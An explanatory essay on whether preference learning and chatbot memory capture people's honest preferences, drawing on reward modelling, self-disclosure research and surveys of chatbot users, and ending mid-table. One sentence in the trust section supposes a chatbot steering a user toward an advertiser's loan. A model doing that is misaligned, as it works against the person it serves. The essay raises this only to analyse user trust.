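# Whether AI systems can learn honest human preferences when disclosure depends on trust

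## What does it mean to learn a person's preferences from what they disclose?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words. A preference here is a person's ranking of one outcome or response over another. Companies that build chatbots use preference learning during training, when paid raters compare answers, and increasingly afterwards, when a chatbot draws on a user's past conversations. In both cases, the system can learn only from what people reveal. How much they reveal depends partly on trust, meaning the expectation that the listener will not judge, expose or misuse what they say.

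Suppose Ruth, an accountant, asks a chatbot whether she should leave her firm for a small design studio. She writes that her work bores her, that she is comfortable with risk and that she has always wanted to make things. All of this is true, but she leaves out the $15,000 she owes on credit cards and a chronic illness whose treatment her employer's insurance pays for. Because of the debt and the illness, she ranks an insured salary above interesting work, at least for the next couple of years. A system that saw only her message would infer the opposite ranking and would probably recommend the studio. If it keeps notes on its users, it might also record that she is "comfortable with risk, values creative work over security", which could shape later advice about her savings or her housing.

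In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much facts like these matter. They put questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another AI model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a specific person whose profile a health or finance professional had written. For people in comfortable circumstances, the profile made little difference or raised the score. For the most vulnerable people, it lowered scores from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

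The researchers also tested whether users could close the gap by saying more. Adding up to five personal facts to the question raised the score for the most vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point below the generic rating, so users' silence explains only part of the gap. Regular chatbot users also ranked the facts they would be most likely to mention, and their top five largely matched the five that professionals considered most relevant. That is encouraging, but people were predicting their own behaviour, and someone who readily lists a debt in a survey may find it harder to mention in a real request for help. The direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size, because human experts did not check the AI judge's ratings.

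### Learning from comparisons

The usual method for turning human judgements into numbers is older than modern AI. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons, in which a judge sees two items and picks the better one. Each item has a score, r, and the scores determine the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

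Suppose answer A, that Ruth should take the studio job, has a score of 2, and answer B, that she should stay, has a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, and A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

Learning preferences means doing this calculation in reverse, inferring scores from choices. If raters chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. With many items and many raters, a computer searches for the set of scores that makes the observed choices most probable.

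People can't compare every answer a chatbot could give, so developers train a reward model, usually a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Wherever a rater chose one response over another, training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, typically by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) under the formula above. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chatbot by having it generate responses, scoring them with the reward model, and making high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original chatbot, because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike what the raters saw.

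A standard reward model pools the judgements of many raters. A rater who reads Ruth's message knows no more about her than the chatbot does, and could reasonably choose the answer that sends her to the studio.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for one kind of human error. One way to derive it is to assume that each option's appeal at a given moment equals its score plus a random error, and that the person picks whichever option appeals more. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula follows exactly. The random error covers slips, moods and near-ties. But the derivation assumes that people always name the option that seems better to them at the time, so their answers are noisy but sincere signs of what they want.

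If 73 people in 100 favour answer A, but three in ten of those choose B because it sounds more responsible, A wins about 51 comparisons instead of 73. The estimated preference gap, in log-odds, shrinks from about 1 to about 0.04. Collecting more answers of the same sort would make this estimate look more precise without correcting it. Missing answers can also bias the estimate when people have reasons for withholding them.

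### Learning from conversations and stored memory

To learn about Ruth in particular, a chatbot needs evidence from her, and most of it comes from her ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 product announcement, describes how ChatGPT collects this evidence. The first version of its memory, launched in April 2024, saved facts during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats without waiting for a request. OpenAI distinguishes instructions about how to respond, personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences (a user who lives near San Francisco wants local suggestions). Users can review and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers.

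*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated ChatGPT histories of 80 people and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. About half of the entries described the user's state of mind, and nearly three quarters of that half recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals. More than a third of all entries therefore recorded something the user wanted.

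An AI judge with access to each person's full history classed 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One of the 9% was "User likes Nirvana," based on a user's request to "Give me bands like Nirvana." That is a fair guess, though people also look for music on someone else's behalf. However, staying close to Ruth's words would not ensure an accurate record of her preferences. A note that she is comfortable with risk would easily pass this check because she said she was.

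Personal health information was common in one large sample of ChatGPT conversations. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and an AI classifier found such information in 21% of them. However, these people were willing to give researchers their entire chat history, so they may be more open than other users. Counting what they typed also does not measure how much they left out.

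*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a smaller study, gives some idea of how an AI handles the omissions. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a companion bot over several weeks. An AI then used the chats to fill in a 57-item personal values questionnaire that each participant had also completed. Values are broader than preferences, since they concern what a person considers important in general, but the type of inference is the same. On a six-point scale, the AI matched the person's own answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time.

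Some of the AI's errors concerned topics that participants had not discussed. One man gave the security and stability of his country a 5. The subject had never come up, and the AI gave it a 2 on the grounds that he did not think about it. When he saw this explanation he half agreed with it, which suggests that asking users to check such inferences may not be enough. Another participant pointed out that someone who talks mostly about work will leave a lopsided impression, since "my job is just a certain part of my life". Even without direct discussion, the AI rated a third participant correctly on the same item, based on his talk about strategy games, AI risk and law school. Ruth's message contains no comparable clue to her debts.

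Disclosing the right facts would also help little if the system gave them little weight. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from language models, found that the client's self-reported risk tolerance largely determined the recommended portfolios, while age, income, investment timeline and access to cash had little influence. Sound advice has to consider whether a client can afford losses as well as whether they are willing to risk them, so a portfolio can match a stated preference and still be unsuitable. Ruth's remark about being comfortable with risk could outweigh the other facts about her in the same way.

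### Breadth and depth

Psychologists use the term self-disclosure for telling another party something about oneself. The best-known account of how it develops is social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in 1973. In their view, people in a growing relationship move from surface facts towards private matters, and they continue as long as the benefits of opening up seem to outweigh the drawbacks. Disclosure varies in breadth, the range of topics a person talks about, and in depth, how personal the disclosures are. Macmillan's *Opening Your Self to Others*, a textbook chapter, compares the process to pushing pins into an onion, where the number of pins represents breadth and how far they go in represents depth. EBSCO's *Social penetration theory* lists four stages, from superficial talk to deep intimacy, with a possible fifth in which the relationship breaks down.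 People don't always follow this order, and sometimes tell a stranger on a train things they have never told their friends.

In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea of depth to conversations with chatbots. To test how a user's earlier disclosures affect a chatbot's later replies, they needed simulated users who could open up by fixed degrees. They defined four levels, which Ruth's case can illustrate.

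| Level | What it covers | What Ruth might write |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | Information that reveals little about the self | "I work at an accounting firm." |
| Personal preferences | Likes, habits and characteristics | "I like making things more than checking them." |
| Personal meaning | Experiences, relationships and values that matter to the person | "My father never finished anything he started, and I don't want to end up like that." |
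| Emotional vulnerability | Matters that expose the person to embarrassment or hurt | "I owe $15,000 and I'm ashamed to tell anyone." |

The level depends on how much a person shares and how sensitive it is, whatever the topic. Money can appear at the first level, as the salary in a job advertisement, or at the fourth. Ruth's actual message mentions her occupation and a few things she likes, so it stays mostly within the first two levels. The facts that decide her ranking are at deeper levels.

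Deeper disclosure does not guarantee a clearer preference. Kwok and colleagues illustrate the third level with a simulated user who wants to become a creative director but adds, "i'm still trying to figure out if i actually want the spotlight". From this personal admission, the listener learns that part of the preference does not exist yet.

### Withheld, misreported and not yet formed

An honest report matches what the person thinks they want when they answer. A considered preference is one the person would still endorse after relevant information and reflection. Neither implies the other. Suppose Ruth has never looked up what her treatment would cost without insurance. She could honestly say she wants the studio job but change her mind on seeing the price, in which case her answer didn't express a considered preference. Or she could say that security comes first because it sounds mature,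 while privately disagreeing, and discover after a month of working through the numbers that it does come first for her. That answer would be dishonest even though it happened to match her considered preference. Even if every rater is sincere, the Bradley–Terry method recovers only what people think they want when they answer.

In the original story, Ruth knows she wants the insured salary but withholds that preference. She may be ashamed of the debt, or afraid that news of her illness will reach her employer. An expert reviewer in *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), a study of how language models handle sensitive subjects, described being similarly selective: "I might tell my best friend or my husband, but not my mother." Another reviewer noted that shame can keep patients from disclosing an abortion even when it matters for their later care. Or Ruth may simply not see what her health has to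 do with a question about careers. In that case she might answer a follow-up question without hesitation, and trust would have little to do with her earlier silence.

Now suppose the chatbot asks whether money is a worry and she says it isn't. She has then misreported her preference. She may want to make a good impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Or she may expect any mention of debt to turn the rest of the conversation into a lecture on budgeting, and answer no to prevent it. That would be a strategic report, an answer chosen to influence what the AI does. A participant in the study by Yun and colleagues distinguished withholding from misreporting in a similar way when he compared the two portraits of his values. He thought questionnaires go wrong because "you make yourself feel better", whereas inferences from chats go wrong because they lack context and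 data.

Finally, Ruth may have no settled preference to report. She may not know whether she wants to be a designer or only wants to get away from her manager. If the chatbot presses her to choose, the wording of the question may help produce her answer, which psychologists would call a constructed preference. Stored memory can then make a passing answer look permanent. Zaman and Hoque observed something similar with health, where ChatGPT's memory turned temporary symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. A wish Ruth tried out on one bad evening could likewise be recorded as a lasting preference.

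Any of these situations could leave the same line in the chatbot's memory: "User wants to leave accounting for design." Trust matters most directly when Ruth withholds or misreports a preference, because she has an answer and is deciding whether to give it. If she has not worked out what she wants, trust might make her more willing to think aloud, but she would still have no settled ranking to disclose.

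## Do people disclose more to machines than to other people?

Ruth might mention her debts to a chatbot more readily than to a colleague, since a chatbot won't gossip about her or think less of her, but she might also hold back because it may keep a record. Researchers have compared what people tell machines with what they tell each other since the late 1960s, first using computerised questionnaires and later animated interviewers, robots and chatbots. Most of this research concerns symptoms, habits and feelings rather than preferences. It is still relevant because facts like Ruth's debt and illness often determine what someone prefers, and people hide such facts for much the same reasons they hide preferences.

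### Computer forms

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler, pooled the results of 39 studies that compared computer forms with paper forms or interviews. On average, people disclosed more on the computer. The difference was larger when the alternative was a face-to-face interview, when the questions were sensitive, and when the respondents were medical or psychiatric patients.

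This pattern suggests that having no other person present matters more than using a computer. In an experiment also from 1996, Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith asked people about their sexual behaviour in three ways: on a screen, on a screen with the questions read aloud, and through an interviewer who typed the answers into a computer. As Oates, Crichton and colleagues (2022) recount in *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, people volunteered more when they answered the computer directly. Tourangeau and Smith concluded that the interviewer made the difference and that using a computer had little effect in itself. In 1999, Wendy Richman, Kiesler, Weisband and Fritz Drasgow published a larger meta-analysis, covering 61 studies of social desirability bias. They found almost no overall difference between computer and paper questionnaires, which fits this explanation because someone filling in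 a paper form alone also has nobody watching them answer.

A company that asks its users what they want might therefore get franker answers through a chatbot than through a human interviewer, but no franker than through an ordinary online form.

Changing the medium seems to have little effect on disclosure when people are still talking to a human. Oates and colleagues asked sensitive questions in 154 online interviews, randomly assigning people to seven conditions that differed in medium (video, audio, email, instant chat or a written survey), anonymity and scheduling. They found little evidence that the medium changed what people told them, but with about 22 people per condition, they could easily have missed a modest effect. In the earlier work they review, some studies found more disclosure online than offline, some found less and some found the same amount.

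### One interviewer, two descriptions

An interviewer differs from a form in more than being a person, since an interviewer also sets the pace, reacts to answers and can ask for more. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch, Aisha King and Louis-Philippe Morency used the same interviewer throughout and varied only what participants believed about it. They recruited 239 adults for a health-screening interview with a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen who asked questions and responded to the answers. They told some participants that a computer program controlled her and others that a human operator did.

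Participants who believed they were talking to a program reported less fear of self-disclosure. They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to make others see one favourably. Researchers usually detect this with questionnaires that check whether people claim implausible virtues, such as never covering up a mistake. These participants also showed more intense sadness on their faces, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. One participant said they had shared a lot of personal things because a human would have been judgmental.

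The agreement between these measures makes the result more convincing, especially since people control their faces less easily than their questionnaire answers. But the researchers could not check what participants said against the truth, so they showed greater openness but not greater accuracy. The human comparison was also unusual, because participants in that group thought an unseen stranger was watching them and operating a puppet. That may be more unsettling than sitting across from a clinician, which could explain some of the program's apparent advantage.

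In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), Lucas and another group of colleagues tested the virtual interviewer with service members, who often avoid reporting symptoms of post-traumatic stress because of stigma and possible damage to their careers. Twenty-nine people who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan reported their symptoms in three ways: on the official health assessment (which goes into their military records), on an anonymous version of the same checklist, and in a conversation with the virtual interviewer. They reported the most symptoms to the interviewer. In a second sample of 132 current and former service members, participants again reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on the anonymous checklist, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

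Lucas and her colleagues attribute the greater disclosure to the combination of anonymity and rapport. A checklist can offer anonymity, while a human interviewer can build rapport but would find it hard to offer anonymity as well. People may also have disclosed more because a conversation gives them more chances to mention a symptom than a checklist does. The study had no human interviewer, so it can't show that service members would tell a machine more than they would tell a person.

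Evidence from outside the laboratory has a similar gap. Chin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support*, analysed messages about sadness or depression that users in eight countries had sent to SimSimi, a chatbot for casual conversation. They classed about 50% of 148,590 messages as expressing emotional vulnerability, compared with under 8% of 1,978 Twitter posts that an earlier study had taken from a public hashtag about depression. People say different things in a private chat than in front of strangers, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of talking to a machine.

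Chin and colleagues also noticed that the chatbot's users were less likely than the Twitter users to raise matters that call for other people's support, such as advice on everyday difficulties. This limits what a system can learn about preferences, because someone who types "I'm so sad today" has disclosed a feeling without indicating what they would like to happen. Disclosure also varied by region. Western users more often raised mental health, death and other sensitive topics, while users in the five Asian countries used more words associated with sadness. A system that judged openness by only one of these measures would misjudge how reserved people in the other group are.

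### Null and contrary results

The clearest recent result against machines comes from medicine. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation, randomly assigning each to picture a doctor in the room, a doctor on a text chat, or a chatbot called MindGuideBot. Every version used the same script, which opened with the patient saying they felt disconnected from friends and family and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?"

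Participants then rated their disinhibition (how free they felt from the usual restraints on what people say) and their willingness to disclose private mental health information.

| Imagined listener | Average disinhibition | Average willingness to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor in the room | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Doctor on a text chat | 4.52 | 4.23 |
| Chatbot | 4.44 | 3.85 |

The differences in disinhibition were not significant before (p = 0.197) or after adjusting for age and gender (p = 0.192). Willingness to disclose differed significantly overall, with and without the adjustment. People were less willing to disclose to the chatbot than to a doctor in person, by a little over half a standard deviation, but the gap between the chatbot and a doctor on text chat was not significant (p = 0.15). Alsaad and colleagues summarise this as less willingness to disclose "to chatbots than to humans",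 which is broader than the results support. Participants were also less willing to disclose to the doctor on text chat than to the doctor in person, so part of the chatbot's disadvantage may come from communicating through a screen.

The comparison between the chatbot and the texting doctor is even harder to interpret because many participants in the doctor group seem to have doubted that a human was there. The researchers asked participants how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that they had chatted with a machine. The average was 5.92 in the chatbot group and 5.12 in the doctor group. The consultation was also imaginary, so participants had no real secret at stake and no real listener. Alsaad and colleagues attribute the chatbot's low score to a lack of trust, which is plausible, but they measured only disinhibition and willingness to disclose, not trust.

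In three laboratory experiments by Guy Laban and colleagues, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, each person answered aloud personal questions asked by a human, a small humanoid robot and a voice assistant in a smart speaker. The researchers scripted what the machines said and controlled them out of sight. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (Chiang, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which uses these recordings, notes that in single sessions people tend to share less with robots and voice agents than with other people, and often know that they are holding back.

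For their own analysis, they used software to sort the answers into themes, then tested whether any theme came up more often with one listener than another. No difference was statistically significant. The largest was in complaints about poor feedback from lecturers, of which students made 10 to the human, 11 to the speaker and 3 to the robot (p = 0.093).

This result is less informative than it may appear because the experimenters chose the topics. A student who is asked about money will talk about money to either a person or a machine. In the terms of social penetration theory, the design largely fixed the breadth of disclosure, and a count of themes is a poor measure of depth. A student who mentions buying cheaper groceries and one who admits to a gambling problem could both be counted under a finance theme.

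In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, 98 people had an online conversation with what they believed was either a chatbot or a person, though a person was replying in both cases. The researchers asked some of them to talk about their feelings and others to stick to facts. Talking about feelings did people as much good when they thought the listener was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person. Because participants were following instructions to disclose, the experiment is better evidence of the benefits of opening up than of whether people would choose to do it.

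A laboratory experiment published in 2018 by Ryan Schuetzler and colleagues suggests why the advantage of machines might shrink as they improve. The researchers varied how relevant a conversational agent's replies were and whether it had a visible body, and compared people's answers with those from a face-to-face interview and an online survey. On sensitive questions, agents that conversed better drew more socially desirable answers, while having a body mattered less. If people guard their image in front of anything that seems to understand them, the 2014 findings may not apply to current chatbots, which converse far better than any agent in these experiments.

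### Fear of judgement and fear of exposure

The usual explanation for greater openness with machines is that people fear judgement less. Alsaad and colleagues call this machine-mediated disinhibition and distinguish it from anonymity. Someone talking anonymously to a person may still worry about what the listener thinks, whereas someone using a machine under their own name may feel that it cannot look down on them.

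Trust also concerns what happens to a message after the conversation. A company might store it, use it for advertising, lose it in a data breach or hand it to a court. Ruth might feel less ashamed telling a machine about her debt, but if the machine stores every word, she might be more afraid that her employer will learn of her illness. She might therefore tell a chatbot about the debt and a doctor about the illness. Asking her whether she trusts the chatbot would not reveal this difference.

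People can feel that AI doesn't judge them and still doubt that their conversations with it are private. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 58% said they never feel judged after talking to AI, and a further 25% said they rarely do. But only 31% trust "completely" or "quite a lot" that their conversations are private, while 39% trust this only a little or not at all.

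Of the same respondents, 42% agreed that AI makes moral judgements about right and wrong, and 83% rarely or never feel judged by it, so at least a quarter must hold both views. This complicates the idea that people feel unjudged because they think a machine can't judge. Perhaps a chatbot's opinion matters less to users because the chatbot isn't part of their social lives.

Concern about exposure may have its largest effect on people who never start a conversation with a chatbot. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults, about half of whom do not use chatbots. Among these non-users, 54% said a major reason was concern about how their personal information would be used. Only 3% said a major reason was fear that other people would judge them for using one, which is different from feeling judged by the chatbot itself.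 A company's chat logs include only people whose privacy concerns did not keep them away, and what those people disclose may be a poor guide to what others would disclose.

### More disclosure and more lying

People can be less truthful with a machine than with a person, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they hid things mainly because someone was listening. Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel André Maréchal found this in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022). They ran two experiments with 866 people, who tossed a coin in private and reported the results for money, some to a person and others to a machine.

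Nobody could tell whether any one participant was lying, but the researchers could estimate how much a group lied. A fair coin produces a winning toss half the time. If people report a share c of their losing tosses as wins, their reported share of wins will be 0.5 + 0.5c. A group that reports 60% wins has lied about roughly one losing toss in five. Using this kind of estimate, Cohn and his colleagues found that people cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine rather than to a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference.

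People who reported to a human were especially reluctant to claim very lucky results. This suggests they cared about looking honest, since ten wins in ten tosses happens about once in a thousand attempts and would invite suspicion even if true. In the second experiment, people inclined to cheat preferred to deal with a machine when they had the choice. People who volunteer for an automated interview may therefore differ in honesty from those who would rather talk to a person.

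These findings are compatible with those of Lucas and her colleagues. An audience gives people a reason to hide embarrassing truths and a reason not to tell profitable lies. A machine weakens both reasons, so its effect on honesty depends on why someone would misreport. If Ruth would deny her debt to a human adviser out of shame, she may admit it to a chatbot. If she would deny it to avoid a lecture on budgeting, she has the same motive with a chatbot and perhaps fewer scruples about lying. Talking to a machine should therefore reduce social desirability bias but could increase strategic misreporting.

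The distinction matters for the paid raters whose comparisons train reward models. A rater who saves time by picking answers without reading them is misreporting for gain, much like the coin-tossers, and usually submits the ratings to a web page. The analogy is imperfect because a coin toss has a definite result and a preference may not, but it gives no reason to expect raters to be more careful when no one is watching.

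### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many people confide in chatbots vary with the question asked. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of US adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice, while 4% of adults use them for companionship. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites a separate Pew finding that 12% of American teens use them for emotional support or advice, and another national survey that found 18% using AI for personal and relational support.

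Rainie and Husser, who run two research centres at Elon University, found a higher figure, 27% of American adults who use the internet. Staff at *The Washington Post* helped write their questionnaire. Their category is broader than Pew's. According to *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*, it covers personal, emotional or social queries and includes entertainment, so many of these people may never have told a chatbot anything private.

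Of the 27% who use AI socially, a minority (39%) said they tell AI things they would not tell other people. That is about one in ten American internet users. Social users with at most two close relationships were more likely to do so (47%) than those with six or more (32%). Without a chatbot, people with so few close relationships might tell nobody.

*Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026), a Knight Foundation study with the polling company Ipsos, surveyed high school students. Among those who use chatbots, 48% feel freer to speak to them than to the people around them, according to *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives*, a summary by the technology writer Werdmuller (2026). His title presents this as trust, but a teenager can speak freely to a chatbot out of fear of what friends would say, without particularly trusting the company that runs it.

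In the Elon survey, about 73% of respondents also agreed that they are open and honest in their chats with AI, while 26% agreed that they sometimes say things because they think the AI expects it. In Rainie and Husser's breakdown by frequency of use, the two percentages rise together.

| Share of respondents who... | Low use | Moderate use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell AI things they would not tell other people | 14% | 34% | 53% |
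| trust completely or quite a lot that chats are private | 8% | 24% | 47% |
| agree that they are open and honest with AI | 46% | 69% | 84% |
| agree that they sometimes say what they think AI expects | 12% | 19% | 41% |

The heaviest users describe themselves as the most open and are the most confident in their privacy. They are also more than three times as likely as light users to say what they think the AI expects. A single survey can't establish whether frequent use makes people more open or open people use chatbots more. But the results suggest that a company learning mainly from its most active users would get more disclosure and more answers tailored to the AI, often from the same people.

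Although 73% of respondents call themselves open and honest, only 59% agreed that their conversations with chatbots reflect their real values and beliefs. Concealment may not explain all of the gap, because a person who asks a chatbot only about recipes and spreadsheets can be honest with it and still reveal little about what matters to them.

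## Does disclosure deepen as people come to trust a chatbot?

In the Elon survey, the heaviest users of AI were both the most open with it and the most confident that their chats were private. A single survey can't show whether they came to trust the chatbot and then told it more, as social penetration theory would predict for two people getting to know each other. Several research teams have instead followed the same people through weeks of conversations. Their results conflict, partly because the teams studied different chatbots and meant different things by "trust".

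### Three kinds of trust

A person who trusts a chatbot might expect it not to judge them, to keep their words confidential, or to act in their interest. Many people in the Elon survey felt unjudged but doubted that their chats were private. Ruth might feel unjudged and believe her data are safe, yet suspect the chatbot of steering her towards a loan from one of the company's advertisers. She would then have little reason to mention her debt or illness.

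Questionnaires about trust often measure whether people think a chatbot is accurate or good at its job. People can trust a chatbot in that sense, as they trust a calculator, without wanting to tell it anything personal.

### The privacy calculus

Privacy researchers often model disclosure as a weighing of costs and benefits, which they call the privacy calculus. In its simplest form, a person discloses a fact when the benefit, B, exceeds the perceived probability of misuse, p, multiplied by the harm that misuse would cause, H:

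B > p × H

Suppose Ruth would get better advice by mentioning her illness, and she values that benefit at 3 units and the harm of her employer finding out at 40. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of her employer finding out, the expected harm is 4, which exceeds the benefit, so she keeps quiet. If she thinks the chance is 5%, the expected harm is 2, so she mentions the illness. The expected harm equals the benefit when the chance is 3/40, or 7.5%.

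The same gain in trust would not change whether Ruth shares many other facts. If the benefit is always 3, she will share anything with a harm below 30 when she perceives a 10% risk, and anything with a harm below 60 when she perceives a 5% risk. The only facts she newly shares are those with a harm between 30 and 60. She would have named her favourite films anyway, and she keeps a secret with a harm of 200 hidden in both cases. A study that asked only about hobbies, or only about people's worst secrets, could therefore find no effect of trust even if trust mattered a good deal for moderately sensitive facts.

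The other kinds of trust fit into the model too. If Ruth expects to be judged, disclosure has another downside, which she feels as soon as she types, whether or not anything leaks. B rises if she expects the chatbot to act in her interest, because a fact is worth sharing only if the listener uses it well.

People rarely do this arithmetic, and they may have no idea how likely misuse is. The model still shows what has to change before someone speaks up. In it, p is the probability of misuse that Ruth perceives, which may be far from the real one.

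### Disclosure over several weeks

*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) gives the full account of an experiment that Lee's team first published in 2020. For three weeks, 47 university students in Japan talked to a chatbot for seven to ten minutes a day. Each conversation opened with diary-style questions about the student's mood and activities. Every other day, the chatbot also asked two sensitive questions, for example about abuse or how the student would prefer to die.

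One group went straight from the diary to the sensitive questions. The other two made small talk with the chatbot in between, and it gave mostly general replies in one group and described feelings and experiences of "its own" in the other. The researchers had told everyone that they modelled the chatbot on a human counsellor.

Two coders then graded the depth of the students' answers. On the sensitive questions, the groups began at similar levels but differed by the second week. Both small-talk groups expressed deeper feelings than the group without small talk. Students whose chatbot revealed the most about itself gave the longest answers, but they did not express significantly deeper feelings than the other small-talk group. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of small talk than for the effect of a chatbot talking about itself.

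On the diary questions, the same students wrote less after about ten days, and they expressed less feeling on most days of the third week than in the first week. Lee suggests that they may have run out of things to say about their current emotions. So whether disclosure deepened over the three weeks depends on which questions they were answering.

Trust did not rise significantly in any group between the end of the first week and the end of the third. On a seven-point scale, it went from 4.8 to 5.3 in the group without small talk, from 5.6 to 6.0 with the less revealing chatbot, and from 6.0 to 6.3 with the more revealing one. With about 16 people per group and some scores already near the top of the scale, the study could easily have missed a real increase. It also did not measure trust before the first week, and much of the change may have happened during that week.

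The questionnaire may not have measured the kind of trust that mattered most to the students either. Most of its nine items were about whether the chatbot was honest, accurate or reliable. Two covered its interest in the user's needs and tastes, one covered whether users could trust it with personal information, and none covered being judged. But in interviews, students said they could answer freely because they didn't have to worry about the chatbot's reaction. One student knew that researchers would see the answers but felt safe because "I'm facing only the chatbot when giving my answers".

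Lee then extended the study to test a change of audience. The chatbot introduced a mental health professional and had students review their earlier answers to share with that person. In each group, students kept disclosing to the chatbot at about the same depth. This is some evidence that people can stay open when a new reader is added, although a health professional is about the least threatening reader possible. An employer or an advertiser might have had a different effect.

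Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis found a decline over the same length of time. In their 2021 study, 118 people talked to Mitsuku, a prize-winning social chatbot, seven times over three weeks. After each conversation, they filled in a questionnaire on self-disclosure, intimacy, empathy and their attraction to the chatbot as a social partner. These ratings fell over the seven conversations, and feelings of friendship stayed low.

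The two researchers had already told van Zundert (2019), in *Interview on chatbots*, that their participants, mostly students, enjoyed meeting Mitsuku but noticed that it repeated itself and barely recalled earlier chats. The novelty of a first conversation probably exaggerated the decline by raising the starting point. Mitsuku also predates chatbots built on large language models, which repeat themselves less and can draw on past conversations. The result shows that repeated contact alone doesn't bring people closer to a chatbot, but it's weak evidence about how they would respond to a current one.

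In a five-week online experiment, people who talked ten times to Pepper, a humanoid robot, disclosed more as the weeks went on and also came to see it as more social and competent. Novelty can't easily explain this rise in openness.

### People who choose a companion

In *My Chatbot Companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who already had a relationship with Replika, a companion app. They concluded that self-disclosure depends on the formation of trust, and found that this trust had both a practical and an emotional basis. But these people were looking back on relationships that had worked out, and someone who now feels close to Replika may remember trust growing more steadily than it did.

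The team's next two studies followed newer users for 12 weeks. In the first, published in 2022, the team interviewed 25 people and found that relationships formed gradually and mostly as social penetration theory predicts, although people began to open up at different times. In the second, published in 2023, 28 people answered questionnaires every two weeks. The samples overlapped, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

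The 2023 study suggests that the breadth and depth of a relationship do not always grow together. Users talked about a wide range of topics, but the range could narrow as the relationship matured. Some users also felt that conversations about everyday activities, or play and fantasy, were personal and intimate, whereas Lee's coders would have placed plain remarks about a daily routine at the lowest level of disclosure. Narrowing is a problem for a system that learns preferences, because the system may have plenty of evidence about the few subjects a long-standing user still brings up but only old evidence about the rest.

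Dropout can make users seem to open up over time even when nobody changes. Suppose five users disclose at a depth of 2 and five at a depth of 4, for an average of 3. If the five more reserved users leave, the average rises to 4. Skjuve and her colleagues found that technical problems and unpredictable events could lead people to end the relationship, so users who stay for months are unlikely to be typical of those who started. Lee largely avoided this problem by paying students $160 to finish, and few missed a session. But the payment also kept bored students talking when ordinary users would have stopped.

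People who download a companion app may also differ from other people before they ever use it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day experiment with 183 people, found that chatting with a companion bot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But people who wanted more social connection tended to see the bot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. The experiment did not report on disclosure. Still, if the same desire for connection leads people to Replika, studies of its users will tend to overstate how readily other people would bond with a chatbot.

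### When the machine talks about itself

People often feel they should confide in someone who has confided in them. In 2000, Youngme Moon reported that this works with computers too. People gave a computer more intimate answers when it first offered some information about itself. For example, it said that it rarely ran at its full potential, then asked about the person's biggest disappointment. Newer chatbots can go much further than this true remark, for instance by claiming to have feelings.

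In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 Korean students a short session with an AI counsellor that discussed academic stress, relationships and time management. The counsellor presented the same material as plain fact, as a painful experience that someone else had described to it, or as a painful experience of its own. Half the students saw a picture of a faceless robot beside the messages, and half saw a photograph of a woman. The students then rated how close they felt to the counsellor on a seven-point scale.

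| Picture of the counsellor | Plain fact | Someone else's experience | Its own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
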